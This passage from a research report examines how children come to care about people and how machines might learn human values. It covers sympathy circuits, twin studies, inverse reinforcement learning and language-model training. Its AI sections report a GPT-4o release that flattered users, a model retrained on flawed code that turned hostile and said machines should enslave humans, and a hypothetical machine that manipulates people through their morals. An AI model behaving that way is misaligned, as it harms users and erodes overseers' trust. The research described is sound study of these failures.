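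2. The same signal briefly stops his brain from attending to his own body. Normally his ideas about feelings have to match what he is feeling himself. For a moment they don't, so they settle on what fits the rest of his thoughts, which are about Lena, and the idea of misery becomes active.
3. Omar's brain contains a detector that has learned, from his own bad moments, that this idea goes with displeasure. It now signals displeasure.
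4. An innate circuit receives both signals at once. The first means that he is thinking about a person and the second means displeasure, and together they mean that this person seems to be feeling bad.
5. A further innate setting records whether he regards Lena as a friend or an enemy. Because she is a friend, the circuit produces a negative reward, and Omar feels bad. If she were an enemy, he would feel pleased.

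The detector in step 3 has to stop learning while Omar thinks about Lena. His own ice cream is fine, so if the detector kept learning, it would learn that Lena's misfortunes don't predict displeasure of his own. After a few such episodes, he would stop reacting to them.

Byrnes adds that the reaction is stronger when the other person seems important. In simplified form, and with made-up numbers, the reward is a product:

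reward = importance × friendship × how the other person seems to feel

If Lena has an importance of 2, a friendship score of 0.8 and a feeling of −5, the reward is their product, −8. If her feeling rises to +3, the reward becomes 4.8. A stranger who is just as miserable, with an importance of 0.5 and a friendship score of 0.2, gives a reward of only −0.5. An enemy has a negative friendship score, so an enemy's misery gives a positive reward.

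Omar then thinks of giving Lena a lick of his ice cream and imagines her cheering up. The thought is a relief, so his brain strengthens it. After enough such episodes, he wants Lena to be happy as an end in itself. The "thinking of a conspecific" signal also has its own learned detector, which can switch the signal on when he is only thinking of her. This is Byrnes's answer to the problem of the spider. When Lena is ill at home, Omar's worry about her itself produces a real reward signal, so he doesn't unlearn the worry.

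Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes children want people to like them. When a woman turns and looks Omar in the eye, her gaze sets off his detectors while she is thinking about him. From such moments, he learns to want her to feel pleased when she thinks of him, not just to feel pleased in general. This could help explain why a stern look works on a toddler who has just bitten someone.

### How far the evidence goes

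Byrnes is more confident in some parts of this account than in others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the general picture of the brain and the innate and learned detectors "rock-solid" in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, but describes the particular circuits for compassion and other instincts as "much more new and speculative".

The innate detectors have the most support, from experiments on chicks and newborns. Learned detectors are also well established for fear. A rat that has repeatedly heard a tone just before a shock will freeze at the tone alone, and this learning depends on the amygdala, where Byrnes places many of his detectors. His claim that people learn all their concepts from scratch is more controversial than he suggests, because Spelke and other nativists reject it. The pause in attending to one's own body, the circuit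 that combines the signals, and the exact place in the hypothalamus he proposes for the "thinking of a conspecific" signal are conjecture.

Researchers should be able to look for the pause using scalp recordings of the small electrical response the brain produces to each heartbeat. If Byrnes is right, this response should shrink for a moment when a face appears, and shrink less when an equally striking flowerpot appears. If researchers don't see this, Byrnes could still be right, because the pause may be too short or too deep in the brain to measure. If they do see it, they would still have to check that the response doesn't shrink in the same way whenever something interesting gets our attention.

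Byrnes also cites a 2014 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, in which rats could free another rat from a narrow tube. They freed strangers of their own strain, but not of a strain they had never met. Rats raised from birth among another strain freed strangers of that strain, but not of their own. A rat therefore learns from its companions whom to help, much as a chick learns who its mother is. But the rats may have wanted company and not cared about the other's distress, as critics of this kind of experiment have argued. Byrnes says his circuit isn't needed to explain the result, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

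His account does fit some awkward facts about sympathy. *Social drives 1* lists several ways in which someone's suffering can fail to move us. We may not think about them, or not see them as a person, or regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or believe that they are fine. Since sympathy is unpleasant, people also have a motive to look away or to persuade themselves of one of these things. Slaveholders had a strong motive to do so. Sympathy can also extend too far, for example to teddy bears. The children in the study by Reinecke and colleagues thought that pushing a toy bear over hurt it.

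But it is easier to explain both too much sympathy and too little than to predict which will occur. A sharper prediction is that, if faces and voices set off sympathy directly, a child should feel sorrier for a robot that has them than for a plain metal box, even if she believes both are equally able to feel pain.

The larger problem for this report's question is that the circuit responds only to how someone seems to feel. Byrnes says the innate part of the brain cannot use what another person sees or thinks, because it has no way to represent those things. His account could therefore explain why Omar minds whether Lena is sad, but not directly why he might mind that her friends secretly mock her. Byrnes accepts this and concludes that sympathy alone would push us to slip happiness drugs into unhappy people's drinks, or to make someone feel better now even if it left her worse off later.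 He thinks the desire for others' approval usually holds us back.

Immediate sympathy doesn't explain why five-year-olds gave an adult fruit snacks instead of chocolate, but they may have imagined her being sick and reacted to that. If so, a child could come to value wellbeing by applying sympathy to feelings further and further in the future, though nobody has shown that this happens.

### What twins can and can't tell us

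In 2022, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. Studies of twins and other relatives suggest that many values, including political and religious ones, are heritable. If values come from rewards and experience, he argued, genes should not affect them so much.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest formulas are:

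heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

shared environment = identical-twin correlation − heritability

Suppose researchers score twins on kindness, and the correlations are 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.40. The shared environment, which includes whatever makes children in the same family alike apart from their genes, accounts for 0.05 of the variation. The remaining 0.55 comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error.

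In a 2006 study of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin asked parents how kind and helpful their children were. At age two, genes accounted for 32% of the differences between children and the shared environment for 47%. At seven, they accounted for 61% and 3%. A likely reason is that older children have more say in whom they spend time with and what they do, so small inborn differences have more chance to grow. But parents may exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins, which would make heritability look higher than it is.

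In 2008, Knafo and colleagues avoided this problem by watching about 400 pairs of twins react when their mother or an experimenter pretended to be hurt. Between 14 and 36 months, the influence of genes again increased and the influence of the shared environment decreased. In 2020, Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam reviewed twin studies of values more broadly, such as whether people rank kindness above power or security. They concluded that genes explain a moderate share of the differences, and that most of the rest comes from experiences family members don't share.

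Miller is right that genes affect what people value. But heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a population goes with differences in their genes, not how much of a trait is inborn. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers is not very heritable, even though genes direct the growth of fingers. If every child had the same inborn mechanism for caring about people, its heritability would be zero. Twin studies can help explain why some people care more than others, but Bostrom is asking why people care about persons and not flowerpots.

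High heritability doesn't show that genes contain the value, either. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable, although he doubts that evolution built in any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how fast certain parts of the brain learn. Party preferences also run in families partly for genetic reasons, though nobody supposes that a gene represents a political party. Similarly, a gene that made smiles slightly more rewarding could make a child kinder on Pope and Turner's theory, and a gene that made faces more arousing could do so on Byrnes's. Miller's evidence shows that genes make a difference, which none of these theorists denies.

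Twin studies would be more informative if they measured the simple biases that these theories rely on. In 2017, John Constantino and colleagues tracked where 166 toddler twins looked while watching films of people. Time spent looking at the eyes correlated at 0.91 in identical pairs and 0.35 in fraternal pairs. The simple formula for heritability, which doubles the difference between the two correlations, gives an impossible 1.12, so the estimate is rough, but genes clearly have a large effect. Looking at eyes is the sort of behavior an inborn detector could control, and Byrnes's account depends heavily on it.

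Researchers could follow such twins until they are four or five, and see whether those who looked more at eyes become more concerned when someone is hurt. If they do, and if the same genes account for both, that would be the first good sign that a simple inborn bias can lead to a value. The theories also predict that identical twins, who have the same inborn biases but not all the same experiences, will be alike in how readily they become attached to people, and much less alike in whom they become attached to.

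## Machines that learn human concepts and values

Children come to care about people without anyone having to understand how it happens. Someone who wants a machine to acquire human values in the same way has to decide what to build, and there is a simple argument that she can't do so safely:

1. She will have to leave out or change parts of the human process, since a machine has no hunger, no mother and no long childhood.
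2. To know which changes are harmless, she must know which parts do the work.
3. Nobody knows this yet, so she can't list in advance what will go wrong.

The Royal Navy once made a mistake of this kind. It had kept its sailors free of scurvy with lemon juice, and many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the Navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made most voyages short, so hardly anyone noticed until scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875.

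The third step is hard to dispute at present. Even Byrnes, whose account of how sympathy could work is the most detailed, calls its central circuits speculative. It is less clear how closely a machine would have to follow the human route, and researchers have so far built systems that follow it only partly.

### Working out what Alice wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it, much as ten-month-olds seem to infer how much a ball wants something from the walls it will jump over to get it.

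The method can go wrong when the observer and the person understand a situation differently. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through a building that is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the way concludes that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

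An example with made-up numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an observer watches Alice on three days and at first thinks her equally likely to prefer either place. On the first two days the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes for fast food. On the third day she is in another part of town, where both places open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. Suppose also that each day she has a 0.95 probability of going to her favorite of the places she thinks she can reach, and a 0.05 probability of going to the other.

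If the observer assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked building, the probabilities of these three trips are:

if she prefers fast food: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045

if she prefers the bakery: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024

The odds are 19 to 1 that she prefers fast food, a probability of 0.95. Watching for longer strengthens this wrong conclusion, because each further trip to the fast-food place while the bakery is in the courtyard multiplies the odds by 19.

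A second observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Alice doesn't know the way through. If she prefers fast food, the trips are as probable as before. If she prefers the bakery, their probability is now:

(0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.95²) × 0.95 = 0.43

This observer assigns a probability of about 0.90 to her preferring the bakery. The second observer uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences and her beliefs about the town together.

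Rane and colleagues compared two programs of these kinds on mazes in which simulated walkers either did or didn't notice gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, the walker could see a way to her favourite goal in only one maze out of three. The program that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong about her preference, while the one that also inferred what she had noticed was right. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% worked out her preference in this case, and at least 98% did in each of the three easier cases.

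People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the second program and at 0.76 with those of the first, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions also warned participants that some walkers might not pay attention to the gaps. The experiment therefore shows that people can take someone's ignorance into account after a reminder, but it does not show whether they do so unprompted.

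Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a program can lose by assuming the wrong picture. The limit increases with the largest possible reward, the difference between the two pictures, and the factor γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 when γ is 0.99 and the program plans much further ahead. The limit describes the worst case, but it suggests small misunderstandings could matter more in machines that make long plans.

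In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude that humans and machines must share concepts before machines can share human values. Wellbeing illustrates this better than the example of Alice, who lacks a fact about a door rather than a concept. Suppose a program watches five-year-olds give someone fruit snacks when she has asked for chocolate that would make her sick. If the program can represent what people ask for and what they enjoy, but not what is good for them, the best explanation it can find for this act of care is that the children like to disappoint people.

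The second program avoided this kind of mistake in the mazes because the researchers had built in the possibility that walkers might overlook the gaps. For wellbeing, somebody would have to supply the missing concept or explain how a machine could form it.

### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues, including the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, used inverse reinforcement learning to teach programs how generous to be. They modeled their approach on how children pick up the values of the people around them by watching.

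The participants were 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The cook on the left is close to the onions, and the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The cook on the left can pass an onion across, but this takes time that could be spent making soup to earn points. Each participant controlled the cook on the left. A computer controlled the other cook, although the participants didn't know this. In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14.

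The researchers then used 2,958 recordings of participants carrying an onion, of which 476 ended with the participant sharing it. A program started with a trial reward function, calculated how someone with those rewards would play, compared this with what the participants did, adjusted the function and repeated the process. The rewards could depend on 18 numbers that described the kitchen, including one for whether there were onions in the pot. The table shows two of the learned rewards, scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1. Oliveira and colleagues also trained two programs for comparison, one on recordings in which players always shared and one on recordings in which they never did.

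| Program trained on | Onions in own pot | Other cook has an onion |
|---|---|---|
| Players who never share | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Players who always share | 1 | 1 |

The program trained on Latino participants still placed a higher value on sharing in six rearranged kitchens. It also gave more in a new game about money. In that game, the program earns a good salary, while a poorer player loses 1.2 units per step on average and earns 2 units every six to ten steps. At each step, the program can give the poorer player one unit or keep it.

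This is an advance on copying what people do, because the program applied what it had learned to choices it had never observed. But the researchers did the most difficult step themselves by telling the program to treat onions and money as examples of "the resource", which a child would have to work out for herself. We also do not know whether the program generalised correctly, since no human participants played the money game.

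It is also uncertain whether the program learned a cultural value. The two groups differed by less than half a standard deviation in the first round and didn't differ reliably later. About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender may also have influenced how people played.

The program gets a reward when the other cook has an onion, and would get the same reward if he were allergic to onions, so it hasn't learned concern for his wellbeing. An eighteen-month-old who passes a woman the broccoli because the woman likes it takes more account of the other person.

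Human players who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, while those who received none hardly changed. The program had no chance to learn this response because the researchers trained it only on the first round, before anyone had received help. It learned an average level of generosity but nothing like gratitude. We can see this omission because the researchers reported both rounds.

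Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine that learns from a community may learn its prejudices, as children do from the adults around them. They suggest filtering the machine's inputs and outputs. This should help with prejudices that people recognise, but a community is unlikely to build a filter for a prejudice it doesn't recognise.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Someone's behaviour can mislead an observer about what they want, even if the observer knows exactly what they understand. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, although they know that this gets them fewer. Inverse reinforcement learning would suggest that they want fewer treats, but they want more and can't stop themselves from pointing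 at the fuller tray.

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that people have come to feel good or bad about because of the rewards that went with them. The rewards can be physical, such as food, or emotional, such as the pleasure of company. Once people feel good about a concept, they may value it for its own sake, even if the original reward stops.

A machine designed on this basis would first learn what a person finds rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to each, and use the map to predict how they would judge situations new to them. Before acting, the machine would check whether the person would approve of the action according to their present values. This check is meant to stop the machine from altering people's brains to make them easier to please.

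This proposal works better than simple sympathy for the girl whose friends secretly mock her. She feels fine, but the thought of false friends would upset her, so the map would show that such a life is bad by her own standards. It would work less well for a child too young to have any idea of false friendship.

Sotala acknowledges that people can want things they don't like, and he concentrates on liking because of an intuition that it matters more. He also says that his account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. An accurate map of somebody's values gives a machine a very good concept of those values, but it doesn't make the machine care about the person. Sotala's machine acts on the map because its designers build it to, and he doesn't explain how.

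His account suggests a pitfall that designers could look for. He thinks animals group situations that lead to similar rewards. He cites a program that learned to play Atari games and came to represent different-looking screens similarly if they were about equally promising. If human concepts form like this, a machine with different rewards might sort the world differently, and its concept of harm might not match ours.

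### Infants and neural networks

Comparing machines with infants is one way to test whether the machines have the early parts of a concept of a person. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed infants and machines the same silent cartoons of simple shapes, without eyes or limbs, moving around a grid. They tested 26 eleven-month-olds on two tasks, and then 58 others on up to six.

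They also tested three neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections. The networks first trained on thousands of similar cartoons and then predicted what the shapes would do next. They used the size of a network's error as a measure of surprise and compared it with infants' looking times. Hein and Diepold later tested a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (2023). They also reported the scores of a program from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), which infers goals from actions, as the programs in the Alice example did.

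The second column shows whether infants in the larger experiment looked reliably longer at the ending that was meant to be surprising. The other columns show the percentage of cartoons in which each program rated that ending as more surprising. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the observer should expect | Infants | Three earlier networks | Transformer | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shape pursues the same object in a new place | Yes | 26–48 | 82 | 99.7 |
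| A new shape may have a different goal | No | 48–50 | 49 | 99.2 |
| A shape changes its goal if it can't reach the first | No | 74–82 | 90 | 99.7 |
| A shape takes an efficient route | Yes | 95–99.5 | 98 | 95.8 |
| A shape that wasted effort before may do so again | No | 50–74 | 30 | 96.6 |
| A shape fetches a key only when it needs one | No | 67–80 | 93 | 98.5 |

The earlier networks failed the first task, which is based on Woodward's experiment with the reaching hand. One predicted that the shape would return to the same place, whatever object was there. Overall, the three networks matched infants' pattern of surprise less well than an imaginary observer who was never surprised.

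The transformer did much better on the first task, but its predictions suggest that it didn't always interpret the scene correctly. It often predicted that the key would vanish at once, before the shape had reached it. In its training cartoons, the key had always been right beside the shape, so picking it up had always been the first step. When a new shape appeared in the second task, the transformer redrew it as the old one 28% of the time. The network was therefore unreliable at telling one individual from another, which is a basic part of having a concept of a person.

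The Bayesian program scored above 95% on every task, including four on which infants showed no clear expectation, so a high score doesn't show that a program thinks like an infant. Its designers also told it which things in each scene were agents and which were objects. Infants have to work this out from what they see, which may be the most important thing they do.

The failures of these programs show that a program can give the right answer for reasons that have little to do with goals, which is also the main worry about using looking times to study infants. The programs are tiny by current standards, so their failures don't show what larger ones can do.

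### What language models know about people

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text is about people, so the training includes far more uses of the words for persons, feelings and harm than any child encounters.

In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models 40 new stories in the style of the marble test. A model passed a story only if it also answered correctly when the character's belief was true. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. But in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to such stories could make an earlier model fail. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person looking at it would believe it contained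 chocolate.

*Video-Only ToM* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and says that models' success with such stories can disappear after minor changes or when the models must also interpret pictures. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), an earlier study found that GPT-4o could tell what another person was able to see but not how the scene would look from where that person stood. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) showed four models 30 pictures and found that the models often misread bullying and cheating. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention after misreading the picture.

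Newer models are much more capable and may no longer make these mistakes. Thirty pictures are too few to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. But bullying is a useful test, because recognising it requires seeing that one person's fun is bad for another.

Less research has examined whether models distinguish feeling good from faring well. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a well-known set of moral questions in 2020, but its section on wellbeing covers only how people feel, because the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. A researcher could ask a language model about the girl whose friends mock her, but a correct answer would be weaker evidence that the model makes this distinction than the same answer from a child. Philosophers have discussed people with false friends for decades, and the model's training data probably includes their work.

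A better test would hide the issue in a practical request. For example, a user could mention a message that would show a careful reader that her friends despise her, then say she is very happy with them and ask for help planning a party for them. A model that gently raised the message would be using a concept of wellbeing without being prompted.

### How developers train values into language models

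A model that only predicts text will continue a cruel conversation as readily as a kind one, so developers train it further. OpenAI described one method in 2022. People rank different answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The same year, the AI company Anthropic described a variation in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model does much of the ranking in place of people.

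In January 2026, Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic explains the reasons for most of its guidance, much as some parents explain why a child shouldn't hit. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. It doesn't define flourishing but asks Claude to rely on what humanity has learned about being good for someone, so it is depending on a concept Claude has already formed from text. Anthropic also says that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the description.

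Language models learn concepts and values as children do in only a few respects, such as the use of approval and explanations. A child feels pain and comfort long before she learns the word "harm", whereas a language model learns the word first and never has to be comforted. We don't know whether that difference matters, which is the situation described in the argument from unknown mechanisms.

Two events from 2025 bear on that argument. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release. Researchers had been writing about flattery in language models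 for years, so the pitfall was already known. But the designers didn't know how much the existing reward was limiting it until they added the new one.

The other event was a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that machines should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have picked up something from the apparent intention behind it.

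This result surprised the researchers, and it is the best evidence so far that changing one part of a model's training can have consequences nobody anticipated. It also shows that testing can reveal them. A few months later, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that accounted for much of the change. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from villainous characters. A little retraining on good examples largely reversed the effect.

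### Understanding morality and following it

*Superintelligence 20* quotes Davis as arguing that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that a superintelligent machine would need to solve it anyway. A machine good at manipulating people, for instance, would have to know what they consider moral, or it would keep giving itself away.

Davis has turned out to be largely right about whether a machine can have the concept. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short descriptions of behaviour with people's average ratings, and found a correlation of 0.95. The model may have read some of the descriptions in training, and averages hide disagreements between people. Still, nobody had to define "wrong" in terms of memory registers, as Bostrom feared a programmer might have to.

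His other claim, that it shouldn't be hard to make such a machine follow human morality, is about holding a value. His own example counts against it, because the manipulator understands people's morals and uses those morals against them. The retrained GPT-4o is a more practical example, because training on six thousand pieces of code changed how it behaved but is unlikely to have erased its knowledge of what harms people.

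Davis also suggests a rule that machines should do nothing that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He points out that people acquire some of their morals in a similar way, and he chooses the dead because a machine can't manipulate their opinions. One reader replied that the machine could rewrite the books about them. Another thought that advanced technology would raise moral questions these people had never considered. Davis also says he would feel safer with the morality of 1700 than with a machine that worked out its own, but many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, which is one of the things he wants the rule to prevent.

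### Other routes to human values

Machines may not need to copy children. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that a very intelligent machine might reason its way to ethics. He notes that nobody can fully specify a complicated goal in advance. Even a machine built to make paperclips has to decide whether something too flimsy to hold paper counts as a paperclip. It must therefore learn what its goal is, which seems to require a standard for judging goals, and that standard would then be its real goal.

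Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, meaning that the machine's goals and beliefs should fit together. He borrows an example of a woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money, she books an operation without anaesthetic for next Tuesday, but she knows that she will care when the day comes and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner would avoid this kind of conflict with her future self. Petersen argues that coherence, together with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour.

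If Petersen is right, the argument from unknown mechanisms matters much less, because a machine could acquire good values without the mechanisms humans use. But coherence doesn't obviously favour kindness. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. His case therefore depends on the extra beliefs, and on whether beliefs alone can make a consistent sadist decent.

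Others object that human development is a bad model because it so often produces cruelty. One reader in *Superintelligence 20* remarks that people agree murder is evil and still kill their enemies, and that if anyone could program values, we would have cured psychopaths long ago. The point about psychopaths is weak, because engineers can retrain and inspect a network in ways that nobody can with a brain.

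The first point is a serious objection to copying how people come to hold values, but not to copying how they form concepts, since cruel people often understand suffering very well. A designer would want to keep the compassion and leave out the hatred, but the two may be linked. In Byrnes's account, for example, a single setting makes a friend's misery painful when it is positive and an enemy's misery pleasant when it is negative. If something like this is right, a designer could prevent the setting from going below zero. If compassion and hatred depend on each other in some other way, removing one might damage the other, and the designer would have no way of knowing beforehand.

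The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests that no single mechanism is likely to give machines human values. It recommends combining mechanisms inside and outside the machine, with regular checks throughout the machine's use. This is sensible advice for designers who can't predict every failure, but it works best for failures that show up early and in ordinary conditions. The failure of the Royal Navy's lime juice to prevent scurvy, for example, did not.

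Machines also offer a way to reduce this ignorance, because researchers can deliberately leave out one part of the training, which they could never do to a child. They could train many copies of a program in the same simulated household, giving some no reward when others smiled, some no reasons for rules, and some no comfort when they failed. They could then test which copies still helped someone when nobody was watching, and which withheld chocolate from someone if it would make her ill. If only the copies that never heard reasons handed over the chocolate, researchers should study much more closely what parents say to three-year-olds about sweets.
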